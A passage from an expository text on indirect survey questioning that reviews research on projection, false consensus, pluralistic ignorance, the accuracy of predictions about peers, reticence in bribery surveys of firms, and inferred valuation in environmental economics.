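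Dawes accepts the finding and agrees that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is a truly false consensus effect. Vanberg's note predicts that if projection is rational inference, it should disappear when people repeat a game and learn what others do. Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting after the researchers told them about others, but the experiments don't quite test this prediction. The 20 participants the researchers described were imaginary, and the correct percentages in the first experiment always concerned a statement the student had already finished with.

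Krueger had found a limit to the bias in earlier work with Zeiger. Students projected too much when they estimated the answers of people in general or of their own sex, but not when they estimated those of the opposite sex. Together with Hoch's results, this implies that answers to an indirect question should reflect respondents' own positions more when it asks about a group they feel they belong to than when it asks about outsiders.

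### Pluralistic ignorance

People can also make the opposite mistake of believing that others differ from them. In the most studied form of pluralistic ignorance, the majority of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others accept it.

The standard example is drinking at American universities. In a 1986 study, Perkins and Berkowitz gave students five statements about alcohol and asked which best matched their own view and which best matched the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose one of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two as the campus attitude. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports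 these figures and summarises research that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. In that research, Princeton students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how united their peers were in support of drinking.

Each student knows her own misgivings but sees only what other students do, and at a party they all seem to be enjoying themselves. She judges their opinions by their behaviour without noticing that they could judge hers the same way. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives this explanation and cites a similar finding that students were much less comfortable with casual sex than they believed their peers were.

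Alternatively, the students' answers about themselves may have been wrong. The Society Pages, a sociology website, raises this possibility about survey figures in which 21.1% of students reported drinking on 10 to 29 occasions in the past month, while students believed that more than half of their peers drank that often. The same dispute arose over the Chicago students and their chatbots, and answers to the two questions cannot settle it.

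Schroeder and Prentice have some experimental evidence. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 new students attended one of two kinds of discussion. One presented data on how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking, and the other, the control, was about making responsible decisions. When some of the students were followed up four to six months later, those who had heard about the misperception reported drinking significantly less. This is what we would expect if a mistaken belief about their peers had been encouraging them to drink. But drinking was again self-reported, and students who had heard that their classmates were less comfortable with drinking than they seemed might still have been more reluctant, months later, to admit to it.

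Among the men in Prentice and Miller's research, private attitudes moved over time towards the position that they wrongly attributed to the average student. The link between people's own positions and their estimates of others, known as the false consensus effect, could therefore arise from conformity as well as from projection. Krueger and Clement looked for conformity in their third experiment. Of the students who heard about the 20 agreeable participants before making their own choice, 43% said they would wear the board, against 31% of those who chose first. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Krueger and Clement concluded that the students' own choices were probably influencing their estimates, rather than the other way round, but the result is compatible with some influence in both directions.

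Ross and colleagues pointed out that false consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur in the same group. The false consensus effect concerns the difference between two groups' estimates, while pluralistic ignorance concerns how far everybody's estimates are from the truth. The speeding-ticket story shows both. Only 46% of the students said they would pay the fine. Those who would pay thought that 71.8% of their peers would, and those who would go to court thought that 51.7% would. The gap of about 20 points between these estimates shows false consensus, and the fact that both were too high shows pluralistic ignorance.

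### A formula for a mixed answer

Hoch modelled prediction as a matter of weighing one's own attitudes against whatever else one knows about a group. A simple formula of this kind can describe the answer to an indirect question:

*I = wS + (1 − w)G + e*

Here *I* is the answer, *S* is the respondent's own position, and *G* is the respondent's picture of the group, whether from knowledge or from a stereotype. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the answer that comes from *S*. The last term, *e*, is noise, for example from a careless reading of the scale.

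Suppose *w* is 0.3 and everybody pictures the group at 5 on a ten-point scale. Ignoring noise, a respondent whose position is 6 will answer 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3, and one whose position is 2 will answer 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1. The 4-point difference between their positions becomes a 1.2-point difference between their answers.

The weight of 0.3 is realistic for some questions. Score *S* as 100 for people who would do an act and 0 for people who would not. If both groups have the same average picture of everyone else, *w* is the gap between their mean estimates divided by 100. By this calculation, the sandwich-board studies give a weight of about 0.3, and the four stories give weights from 0.09 to 0.21. The rule for drawing chips sets *w* at 1/3 for somebody with no other information and at 1/23 for somebody who has seen 20 other people's choices, whereas Krueger and Clement's students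 still had a weight of about 0.15 after seeing 20. The weights measured in these studies probably overestimate projection in the strict sense, since people who associate with others like themselves will start with different pictures of the group.

The shrinkage matters to a survey researcher because the noise does not shrink with it. Suppose respondents' own positions have a standard deviation of 2, while their pictures of the group, which vary independently, and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. With *w* at 0.3, the correlation between the indirect answers and the respondents' own positions is about 0.44. Ordering accuracy, meaning how well the answers separate high cases from low ones, is then modest even though every respondent is projecting.

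Averaging over many respondents removes the noise but not an error they share. Suppose students' real comfort with heavy drinking averages 4 out of 10, and they all picture the typical student at 7. Their average answer about the typical student will be 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1, a level error of 2.1 points.

A researcher cannot work out both *S* and *G* from an indirect answer alone, because the answer is one number that depends on at least two unknowns. With *w* at 0.3, an answer of 4.1 could come from the person above, who is at 2 and thinks the group is at 5, or from somebody who is at 9 and thinks the group is at 2, since 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 is also 4.1. The researcher does not know *w* either, and it may differ between respondents.

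Asking respondents for their own position would supply *S*, but only if they answered honestly. Dishonest answers would also distort an estimate of *w*. Suppose that 40 students in 100 have cheated but only 20 admit it, and that everybody pictures 50% of the others cheating and gives their own behavior a weight of 0.3. Cheaters will estimate that 65% of students cheat, and non-cheaters 35%. But the researcher will count the 20 cheaters who deny it with the 60 non-cheaters, which raises that group's average estimate to 42.5%. The researcher will then find a gap of 22.5 points instead of 30, and conclude that students project less than they do.

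## 1993 to 2000: the first controlled tests of validity

In *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993), Robert Fisher wrote that his fellow marketing researchers had often used indirect questions but knew little about whether they reduced bias. An indirect answer alone does not show how much of it comes from the respondent, so Fisher looked at how answers changed when the question changed.

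### Fisher's three studies

Fisher asked some respondents direct questions and others indirect questions, then compared the two groups. Both kinds of question had fixed answers, whereas Haire had asked for a description. Fisher's three studies covered several product categories and more than one wording of the indirect question, and the results were consistent.

Indirect questioning changed people's answers about matters open to social influence, such as whether they would want a product because it impresses their friends, but made no significant difference to answers about socially neutral matters, such as whether the product works well. Respondents also attributed an undesirable trait to someone outside their own group, but not to someone in it. Fisher concluded that people answering the indirect questions had projected their own beliefs and evaluations onto the person they were asked about.

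The market-research consultant Peter DePaulo reports in *Toward a broader definition* that indirect answers in Fisher's research predicted purchase intentions better than direct ones did, and he considers this the most important result. How much it proves depends on whose intentions they were. If respondents stated their own intentions, then what they said about other people contained information about themselves. If the intention questions were also about a typical buyer, the result shows only that respondents' picture of that buyer was coherent. In both cases the intentions were self-reports, so the result doesn't show that indirect answers predict actual purchases.

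Marketing researchers still rely on the paper. Gregori and colleagues cite it for the claim that consumers project their own behaviour and beliefs onto others.

### The design repeated with running shoes

*The Phantom of the 'Responsible Consumer'* (Kilian and Mann, 2021) used Fisher's comparison of sensitive and neutral items in two online experiments in Germany. In one experiment, 306 people saw a product with a poor carbon rating on a page that looked like Amazon's. Half said how far they agreed with statements such as "I would purchase the offered product", and the others said how far a "typical German consumer" would agree. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.13 for the direct question and 5.01 for the indirect one. On average, the first group said they would probably not buy the product, and the second said the typical German probably would.

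In the other experiment, respondents read about child labour at the factory of a fictitious brand of running shoe. These are the averages for the 84 people who answered for themselves and the 80 who answered for a typical consumer:

| Statement or question (1 to 7) | Direct | Indirect | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would buy the shoe | 2.50 | 3.88 | Yes |
| I would recommend it to friends | 1.86 | 2.88 | Yes |
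| I would have a guilty conscience if I bought it | 5.43 | 4.64 | Yes |
| I would be personally responsible for the injustice | 5.30 | 4.60 | Yes |
| Buying such products holds back improvements for workers | 5.58 | 5.50 | No |
| The shoe is comfortable | 4.77 | 5.06 | No |
| The shoe is durable | 3.73 | 3.75 | No |
| How important is comfort in a running shoe? | 6.33 | 6.18 | No |
| How important is durability? | 5.76 | 5.41 | No |

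The results follow the pattern Fisher had reported, except that the two forms produced similar answers on the statement about holding back improvements, even though it is a moral matter. Kilian and Mann suspect that the article about child labour made the problem too vivid for anyone to play down.

Another group answered using a version of randomised response, in which a digital die determined whether they were to give their true answer or a number generated by the die. On the sensitive items, their averages did not differ significantly from those of the indirect group. Kilian and Mann take this as support for indirect questioning, because two methods of reducing embarrassment gave similar results. But when Begin and Boivin made a similar comparison in 1980, randomised response agreed with the direct questionnaire, and the "most people" form differed from both. Neither comparison included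 a record of what people did.

*The importance and efficacy of controlling for social desirability response bias* (2023) found, in a sample of 365 business majors, that neither self-administered questionnaires nor indirect questions were enough to control social desirability bias.

### Whether a stereotype would give the same results

We would expect Fisher's results if respondents project their own views onto others, but we would expect similar results if they simply have a lower opinion of others than of themselves.

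On items open to social influence, direct and indirect answers could differ even if nobody is hiding anything. Dunning argues that people recognise the pressure that the crowd's opinion puts on others, but think that they themselves act freely on their own intentions. Someone with this outlook could sincerely say that a typical shopper buys things to impress the neighbours and that she does not.

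The neutral items show that the indirect wording did not shift every answer. But a respondent can believe that other people are vainer or less principled than she is without believing that they care less about comfortable shoes. Some neutral items are also weak tests. "The shoe is comfortable," for example, describes the shoe, so there is little reason for the answer to depend on who is wearing it.

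A stricter test would include topics that embarrass nobody but on which respondents think other people differ from them, such as taste in music. If respondents also answered direct and indirect questions differently on these topics, embarrassment could not explain that difference.

The result about in-groups and out-groups is the hardest to interpret as projection. One argument for that reading is that respondents feel implicated by questions about their own group, and so reveal an unflattering trait only when they can attribute it to outsiders. But people who think badly of outsiders would give the same answers without having the trait themselves. The result also conflicts with Krueger's work with Zeiger, in which students projected too much when estimating the answers of their own sex but not those of the opposite sex. If respondents were using themselves as a guide to others, a trait they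 had should have appeared in their answers about their own group. Fisher could still be right if he means projection as a defence, in which people attribute their own unwelcome traits to others, and not the ordinary inference from oneself to others that Krueger measured. In that case, evidence for one kind of projection is not evidence for the other.

Kilian and Mann ran another test of whether respondents in the indirect group had projected their own sense of moral obligation onto the typical German consumer. They asked everybody, directly, whether the people important to them expected them to consider a product's carbon footprint. Psychological theory predicts that these expectations will be related to a person's own sense of moral obligation, but not to the one they attribute to a typical consumer. The correlation was 0.33 when respondents answered the moral obligation questions for themselves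 and 0.25 when they answered for the typical consumer. The difference was not significant, and Kilian and Mann concluded that the indirect group had projected.

This is evidence against the idea that everyone was reporting the same fixed stereotype, which would have given a correlation of about zero. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were mainly projection. With 150 people in the indirect group, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one from about 0.09 to 0.39. Respondents who gave their own position a weight of only 0.3, as in the worked example of the mixed-answer formula, would produce a correlation of about 0.15 (0.33 × 0.44), well inside that range. Friends could also influence answers about the typical German independently of the respondent's own attitude, since someone whose friends and family care about carbon footprints may conclude that Germans in general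 do.

### Prediction as a source of noise

Fisher himself took up the problem with Gerard Tellis in a 1998 conference paper subtitled "Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?" They objected that some respondents take an indirect question literally and try to predict what the third party would say. These predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the respondents' own attitudes, such as which people they know or how cynical they are. This adds variance to the answers that doesn't help a researcher learn about the respondents.

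In the worked example, indirect answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the respondents' own positions. Suppose a direct question about the same subject is equally noisy, and respondents inflate their answers by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 because some flatter themselves more than others. The average answer will be 2 points too high, but the correlation between answers and true positions will be about 0.82. A researcher who wants to know which respondents care more about the environment would do better to ask them directly, despite the inflated answers.

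This assumes that people with more to hide do not distort their answers more, which is often false. Most of the Ugandan tax evaders, for example, denied evading. When most of the people a researcher is looking for give the same answer as everyone else, a direct question also fails to rank people accurately, and even a noisy indirect question may be better.

Jo's *Controlling social-desirability bias via method factors of direct and indirect questioning* (2000) proposes asking questions both directly and indirectly, then analyzing the answers with a structural equation model. Such a model treats answers as effects of quantities that can't be measured directly, and uses the correlations among the answers to estimate how strongly each quantity affects each answer. Jo adds "method factors" to the model, which are meant to absorb whatever answers share because of the form of the question rather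 than its subject. What remains should be closer to the attitude the researcher wanted to measure.

It is hard to tell what a method factor has absorbed. Answers to a set of indirect questions will resemble one another if respondents are all being more candid, but also if some respondents have a better opinion of the typical consumer than others do. Both cases produce the same correlations. Jo's article also discusses applying the method to other kinds of data, such as peer evaluations and physical observation, which seem more promising because they bring in information that does not come from the respondent.

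### Daffodils, votes and cooperation

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared what people predicted with what people did, though not to test a survey technique. Psychologists had often found that people think themselves more generous than their peers, and Epley and Dunning wanted to know whether people are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves.

In one study they asked students about an upcoming American Cancer Society daffodil sale. Eighty-three percent said they would buy a daffodil, and on average the students thought that 56% of their peers would. According to the science journalist Benedict Carey, the researchers found five weeks later, during the sale, that 43% of the same students had bought one.

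They found much the same with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Dunning reports these results along with results from a voting study, in which students in a large psychology class said whether they would vote in a presidential election. He credits both to Study 2 of the same paper, so at least one attribution must be wrong.

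| Behaviour | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual | Level error, self | Level error, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 points | +13 points |
| Cooperate in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 points | +3 points |
| Vote | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 points | +6 points |

People overestimated both themselves and their peers, but their errors about peers were much smaller, leaving those estimates nearly right.

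This looks like a success for indirect questioning, but not for the reason its users have in mind. The students need not have been hiding anything. Epley told Carey that people predict their own behaviour by simulating the situation, and that their intentions guide the simulation. A student who means to buy a daffodil pictures herself buying one, without considering that it might rain or that she might forget her purse. She is more realistic about other students. In two further studies, Epley and Dunning found that people readily used base rates (how often people in general do something) to predict others' behaviour, but were unwilling to apply them to themselves.

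The better estimates therefore came from what the students knew about other people. Projection may even have made the daffodil estimates worse. If students gave their own intentions a weight of 0.3, a figure taken from the sandwich-board studies, their average estimate of 56% implies that their other beliefs about their peers pointed to about 44%, almost exactly the true figure. That weight may not apply to daffodils. With the same weight, the cooperation results imply that students' other beliefs pointed to about 55%, below the true 61%, so projection would have made those estimates more accurate.

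Questions about others have an advantage over the masking techniques, which do not reduce self-deception. Asking students about their peers avoided self-flattery, but the answers no longer described the students who gave them.

### When the estimates of others go wrong

Estimates about other people are sometimes less accurate than this. Dunning describes a study in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of participants who were either alone or in a group of three. People are usually slower to help in a group, since each takes a cue from the others' hesitation. In the study, 50% of participants helped when alone and 23% when in a group. Students who only heard about the situation estimated their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases, and other students' chance at 72% alone and 50% in a group.

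The estimates about others were thus 22 and 27 points too high, a larger error than in the daffodil study. But those estimates fell by 22 points between the two situations, and actual helping fell by 27, whereas the students' answers about themselves did not fall. An indirect question can therefore be useful for comparing two situations even when both estimates are wrong.

Dunning notes that people know their own doubts and inhibitions better than they know other people's, and often consider themselves more shy, self-critical and indecisive than others. Students made a similar mistake when they misjudged how comfortable their classmates were with heavy drinking. Researchers can therefore expect more accurate answers to questions about other people's visible acts than to questions about their private feelings.

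The need for an indirect question also varies between populations. At a summer school on Mallorca, researchers asked children how many sweets they would donate to other children if asked, and how many the others would. A week later, the British children gave far fewer than they had predicted. The Spanish children gave about as many as they had predicted, so a direct question would have worked well enough for them. Both groups predicted their peers' donations accurately. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) found the same contrast in three studies, in which people from individualist cultures overestimated their own generosity much more than people from collectivist cultures did.

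How a question refers to other people can also shift estimates by as much as the errors in the daffodil study. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning (2013) described a survey of academic honesty to 91 Yale undergraduates. Some estimated the percentage of surveyed students who had been honest in the past month, averaging 48%. Others estimated how likely it was that one randomly selected student, with the initials LB, had been honest, averaging 62%. The two answers should match, because the chance that a random student is honest is the share of honest students.

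In a follow-up with 307 Cornell students, the gap appeared for good deeds but not for bad ones. Students thought a randomly chosen person had a 41% chance of giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger in the next month, but that only 29% of students would do so. For copying a neighbour's exam answers, both estimates were 25%. Critcher and Dunning argue that thinking about one person brings to mind that person's conscience, which people believe drives good deeds in particular, while thinking about a population brings to mind social pressure. They also tested whether students projected more onto individuals than onto populations and found no difference, so the wording changed how students pictured the other person but not how much they relied on themselves as a guide.

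This qualifies Fisher's finding that his results were consistent across wordings. Two wordings can both move answers in the expected direction, relative to the direct question, and still give results 14 points apart.

### Accurate about the group, uninformative about the person

The daffodil figures are averages, which can be accurate even if individual answers don't help predict who will buy. Suppose 43 of 100 students will buy a daffodil, and all 100 estimate that 43% of their peers will. The level error is zero, but buyers and non-buyers have given the same answer, so a researcher can't use it to tell them apart.

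Suppose the researcher also asks the same students how likely they are to buy a daffodil themselves, and every student who later buys one says 90% while every other student says 78%. The average is 83%, which is 40 points too high, an error as large as the one Epley and Dunning found. Yet the answers separate buyers from non-buyers perfectly. The researcher should therefore ask about peers to estimate how many daffodils to order, but ask students about themselves to decide whom to telephone.

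In what Dunning calls "one of our voting studies", people's predictions about themselves correlated 0.51 with whether they voted, and predictions by a peer correlated 0.48, so the two ordered people about equally well. Each peer had five pieces of information about a particular person's view of the election and predicted that person's behaviour. Someone answering an indirect question about "most students" has no such information and isn't trying to distinguish between people, so the result doesn't show that indirect questions order people as well as direct ones do.

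The self-predictions in that study must also have used a finer scale than yes or no. If 90% of people say that they will vote and 61% do, the highest possible correlation between the two is about 0.42, even if every voter said yes. When people flatter themselves so much that nearly all of them give the same answer, their answers become worse at ranking them as well as at estimating the overall rate.

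Outsiders who know something about a person can add to what she says about herself. Bownds (2016), in *predicting whether you are going to vote*, reproduces the abstract of two studies of campaign calls, with 4,463 and 3,064 citizens. Most of those who said they would vote did not. But among them, people whom callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. Dunning cites research in which people who knew a student well, her roommates and parents, predicted how long her romance would last more accurately than she did.

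An indirect question orders respondents correctly only to the extent that what they say about others tracks what is true of themselves. The percentages for daffodils, votes and cooperation don't measure this link. Two of Critcher and Dunning's studies come closer, because students also said which of the acts they expected to do themselves. Students who expected to do something gave higher estimates for others, by about a third of a standard deviation in one study and two thirds in the other. These gaps correspond to correlations of at most roughly 0.16 and 0.32. The correlations are with students' forecasts of their own behavior, and Epley and Dunning had shown that such forecasts are inflated.

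In another study, Critcher and Dunning told 126 students about an experiment that asked people to write an essay in favour of cutting services for students with special needs. The students estimated how many people would comply and gave their own opinion of the cuts. How strongly a student opposed the cuts did not predict how many people she expected to write the essay. However, most of the students were strongly opposed, so their opinions varied little and a link would have been hard to detect.

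## 2005 to 2024: bribery surveys that ask managers about other firms

Economists who study corruption use indirect questions to find out which firms pay bribes and how much. They can rarely check the answers against behaviour, since people who pay bribes try not to leave records.

### "Establishments like this one"

Much of the data comes from the World Bank Enterprise Surveys, in which interviewers question the owners and managers of private firms, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. The economist George Clarke, in *Estimating How Firm Characteristics Affect Corruption Using Enterprise Survey Data*, counts more than 75 studies that have used these surveys to examine corruption.

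In the World Bank's survey, the interviewer says that firms sometimes have to make gifts or informal payments to public officials to "get things done" with customs, taxes, licences and so on, then asks what percentage of annual sales "establishments like this one" pay for this purpose, on average. The World Bank chose this wording so that managers could report bribes without admitting that their own firm paid any.

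Researchers nevertheless usually read the answers as reports on the manager's own firm. If managers of exporting firms give higher figures, they write that exporters pay higher bribes. Clarke also writes this way to keep his sentences simple, but he warns that nobody can know which firm a manager had in mind. He quotes Treisman's 2007 review, where "it is hoped and assumed" that respondents answer from their own experience.

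Clarke's data cover 286 surveys in 145 countries between 2005 and 2020. Managers at 111,450 of the 131,476 firms that answered the question (85%) said that firms like theirs pay no bribes. Presumably some of these managers have never paid a bribe, and others have paid and denied it.

*Can Indirect Questioning Induce Honest Responses on Bribery Experience Surveys?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2017) describes Clarke's analysis of a 2009 survey of construction firms in Kabul. Some of the firms had bid for Afghan government contracts, while others had bid only for contracts with international organisations. The second group was significantly more likely to say that "establishments like yours" paid bribes, although most people would expect more bribery in government contracts. Firms that avoided government work may have been describing their competitors, and firms that bid for it may have been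 hiding their own bribes. In either case, a researcher who read the answers in the usual way, as admissions about the respondents' own firms, would probably have ranked the two groups the wrong way round.

A reader's comment on the blog suggests another way this could happen. A company with strict rules against bribery may exaggerate how much its competitors pay, out of frustration, or blame a lost contract on a bribe that nobody paid. The firms that bribe least would then give some of the highest figures.

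The blog mainly argues that managers who take the question literally will give their impression of the industry, while those who realise that the interviewer wants to know about their own firm have the same reason to lie as if asked directly. In the formula for a mixed answer, the weight on the respondent's own position is low for the first group and high for the second, but the position the second group gives may be false. The blog acknowledges that people might still feel safer if they could deny that they meant themselves, even when everyone knows what the question is for.

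### Seven noes in a row

Azfar and Murrell (2009), in *Identifying Reticent Respondents*, found a way to identify some of the respondents who hold back. They call a respondent reticent if he sometimes knowingly gives false answers when honest ones could lead others to suspect that he has done something sensitive, whether or not he has.

Their method uses randomised response to detect people who are not candid. In 2004, interviewers questioned senior staff at 514 Romanian businesses about corruption. At the end of the interview, they read out ten questions, such as whether the respondent had ever paid less business tax than the law required. The respondent tossed a coin privately for each question. He was told to say "yes" if it landed heads and to answer truthfully if it landed tails.

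Azfar and Murrell used the answers to seven of the ten questions. The other three were about milder offences, such as using the office telephone for personal business. A wary respondent who realised that ten noes would look suspicious could say "yes" to some of these and still give himself away on the other seven.

Someone who has done none of the seven acts and follows the instructions answers "no" to any one question with probability 1/2, and to all seven with probability (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. Anyone who has done even one of the acts must answer "yes" to that question whatever the coin shows, so only someone who breaks the rule could do it and still answer "no" to all seven. Among 514 people who had done none of the acts and followed the instructions, about four would answer "no" to all seven by chance. In Romania about 10% of the sample did, or some 50 people. Azfar and Murrell classified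 them as reticent, along with three people who refused to take part in the coin tosses.

The test catches people who broke the rule of the game, but they may not be liars. Clarke (2012) points out in *Do reticent managers lie during firm surveys?* that a manager might ignore the coin and truthfully answer "no" each time because he thinks this is more honest than letting a coin toss decide his answer. The people who answered "no" seven times could then be the most virtuous in the sample.

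Azfar and Murrell have some evidence against the idea that the reticent are honest people from honest places. If they were, regions with more of them should have less corruption. But in a separate survey, Romanian households reported more corruption in the trade registry in regions with more reticent businesspeople (a correlation of 0.41).

Clarke tested the idea on wages, a less sensitive topic, using World Bank interviews with managers in Nigeria and some of their workers. Managers reported paying about 1% higher wages for each extra "no" they gave, or 13 to 14% after a correction for errors in the measure of reticence. Their workers did not report higher pay than workers at other firms. This is good evidence that reticent managers misreport in general, though it concerns wages and not bribes.

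The test may work less well in some countries than in others. For nine Enterprise Surveys, Clarke (2022), in *Do Women Misreport Bribe Payments More Often than Men?*, gives the share of respondents who gave seven noes. It was 8.7% in Bangladesh in 2013 but 53.9% in India in 2014. In Nigeria it rose from 15.9% in 2009 to 52.9% in 2014. Candour is unlikely to have fallen that quickly, and some respondents may not have tossed the coin.

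### Did the indirect wording help?

Azfar and Murrell asked some of their Romanian respondents about payments by their own business and others about payments by "businesses like yours". The two groups reported payments at virtually the same rate. Across both wordings, 3.7% of respondents classified as reticent reported an informal payment, compared with 15.4% of the rest, and the gap was similar for both wordings.

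The finding that the gap was similar rests on very little data, since the 3.7% is two people out of 54. The comparison of overall admission rates is more informative because it uses the whole sample, but it could still have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

Reticent respondents also gave different answers when the subject was officials and not businesses. The table shows the share who said that each practice happened at all in the offices that register companies:

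| Practice among officials | Reticent | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring personal acquaintances | 88% | 86% |
| Accepting a gift or payment that a company offers | 81% | 84% |
| Refusing to register a business without a payment | 33% | 50% |
| Taking bribes to reduce fees | 25% | 48% |
| Keeping part of the official fees | 17% | 33% |

The gap between reticent respondents and the others is large only for the more serious practices. Reticent respondents were about half as likely to mention officials pocketing fees, even though this incriminates only the official. Azfar and Murrell note that knowing about such practices suggests, at most, that the respondent is familiar with corruption. That seems to have been enough to keep some people from mentioning them, but fear of the officials could also explain the gap.

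The main study of whether indirect questions reduce lying about bribes used data from a 2011 World Bank survey of 1,001 establishments in Bangladesh and 588 in Sri Lanka. According to *How much of a nuisance is greasing the palms?* (Friesenbichler, Selenko and Clarke, 2015), interviewers asked firms that a tax official had visited whether anyone had expected or requested a gift or informal payment. They asked the other firms whether such requests were typical. The survey also included the question about "establishments like this one" and the coin tosses, in which 12% of respondents gave seven noes.

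Clarke, Friesenbichler and Wong (2015), in *Do indirect questions reduce lying about corruption?*, found that reticent managers reported less corruption than others, and that reticence greatly affected the estimates from both direct and indirect questions. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that reticence resulted from the firm's circumstances. Unexpectedly, reticent managers were less likely than others to refuse to answer, perhaps because they thought a refusal would look like an admission. In Romania, reticent respondents had been much more likely than others to give no answer about payments (22% against 4%), so people apparently differ in how they conceal corruption.

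The tax questions alone would not make a clean experiment. The version a manager heard depended on whether a tax official had visited, and firms that officials visit may differ from firms they don't.

Global Anticorruption Blog reports that reticent managers in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka answered the indirect questions in much the same way as everyone else. This conflicts with the study's own abstract, which is the better guide to what it found. The blog also describes a Nigerian study in which reticent managers admitted less than others when asked directly but did not differ significantly from them when asked about "firms in your line of business". The indirect wording may have made reticent managers candid. It is equally possible that both groups were describing the industry, in which case anything they were hiding about their own firms did not affect their answers. The fact that the gap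 disappeared is therefore not enough to show that the indirect question worked.

These results make sense if reticent people worry about what others will conclude from their answers. A question about "establishments like this one" still invites a conclusion about the respondent's own establishment, and researchers routinely draw it, so asking about other firms does not guarantee candour when respondents can see what their answers would suggest. Asking about a broader group, such as "firms in this country", would reveal less about the respondent, so researchers would also learn less from the answers.

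*Misunderestimating Corruption* (Kraay and Murrell, 2016) estimates how much reticence lowers reported corruption. Its model has separate terms for the share of respondents who are reticent, how often those respondents hide the truth on a given question, and the rates of guilt among candid and reticent respondents. Kraay and Murrell chose the values that best reproduced the average answers to the ordinary and coin-toss questions and the correlations between them. Across ten countries, about half of respondents appeared to be reticent.

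In Peru, 19% of firms said that it was common for similar firms to make informal payments. Kraay and Murrell's adjusted estimate is about three times higher. In nine Asian countries, where the survey asked respondents about their own experience of bribery, the adjusted rates were on average 1.7 times the reported ones. The correction was therefore larger for the indirect question. This doesn't show that the indirect question was worse, because one survey covered Peruvian firms and the other Asian households, but there is no sign that asking about similar firms eliminated underreporting. The Peruvian estimate also assumes, as is usual, that a "yes" about similar firms is an admission. If some managers were only describing their industry, the adjusted figure is not the share of firms that pay bribes.

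### When more admissions come from worse answers

Indirect questions sometimes produce higher figures. *A Comparison Of Randomised Response And Indirect Methods In Measuring Corruption*, a set of slides on Nigerian firms, reports higher estimates from indirect questions than from coin-toss questions. It concludes that the indirect method is preferable "under the 'More Is Better' Assumption".

The comparison is loose because the two methods used different questions. The ten coin-toss questions cover matters such as unpaid taxes and unfair dismissals, but none is about bribing officials. On tax, the coin-toss question was whether the respondent had ever underpaid, while the indirect question was what percentage of sales a typical firm in the sector declares. A manager who had never underpaid but believed that competitors did would raise the estimate of evasion from the indirect question but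 not from the coin-toss question.

The slides also include a result that is hard to reconcile with the one from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Of the Nigerian firms whose respondents answered no seven times, 61% admitted to bribery on the indirect questions, a higher share than in any other group (44 to 59%). These respondents may have been guarded about themselves but open about others, as users of the technique hope. But they may also have taken the questions literally and described only other firms.

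Frédéric Lesne, in *Against the “More-Is-Better” Principle in Corruption Survey Design*, gives a general reason not to prefer a question because it yields more admissions. A new wording can make a question less sensitive, but it can also change how respondents understand it and how well they can answer it.

In the Enterprise Surveys, managers can answer the question about informal payments either as a percentage of sales or as a sum of money. Among firms that reported paying something, Clarke found a median of about 5% of sales for those that answered in percentages and 0.16% for those that gave a sum. After adjusting for differences between the firms, Clarke still found that the percentage answers were about three times as high.

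The percentages look like guesses, even though the more-is-better rule would favour them. Nearly 85% of them were one of seven round numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20), and 16.1% of the managers who gave a percentage answered 5%, while only 1.5% answered 4%. In an earlier study of 15 African countries, Clarke had found similar gaps between percentages and sums of money in answers about power cuts, crime and security costs, which managers have little reason to hide. He thinks managers probably can't work out such percentages in their heads, although his model would fit equally well if those who gave a sum of money were understating it.

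A list experiment addresses the respondent's worry more directly than asking about other firms does, because it hides the individual answer. Duke Center for International Development (2023) describes one on bribery in Vietnam. Respondents read a list of things that "establishments like yours" normally do when government inspectors visit, then said how many of them their own business had done. The familiar phrase only introduces the list, and the question is about the respondent's own firm.

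## 2009 to 2025: economists ask what other people would pay

A government deciding whether to restore a wetland or protect a rare fish has to weigh the cost against what the public thinks the result is worth. Nobody buys or sells these things, so they have no market price. Economists instead describe the policy in a survey and ask people how much they would pay for it.

People often say they would pay more than they do pay, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. *Social desirability bias in the environmental economic valuation* (Lopez-Becerra and Alcon, 2021) cites a 2001 review in which stated amounts were about 3.5 times the real ones on average, and 28 times in the most extreme case. Some of the difference is probably carelessness with imaginary money, but respondents can also look generous in a survey without spending anything.

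### The satisfaction of saying yes

Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *An Inferred Valuation Method*, argued that people get satisfaction from the act of saying they would pay for a good. Their remedy, inferred valuation, is to ask people to predict what others would pay. In simple form, the direct answer is

*D = S + u*

where *S* is what the good is worth to the respondent and *u* is the money value of the satisfaction of saying so. Take a woman to whom a restored wetland is worth €10 a year, and who likes being a supporter of wetlands enough to add €5. She will say €15. A cost-benefit analysis needs the €10, because the other €5 comes from the survey and not from the wetland.

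In a passage that Lopez-Becerra and Alcon quote, Lusk and Norwood suggest that people predict what others would pay by first working out their own valuation. Since the question is not about them, they have no need to "look good", so they leave out the extra €5 and answer €10.

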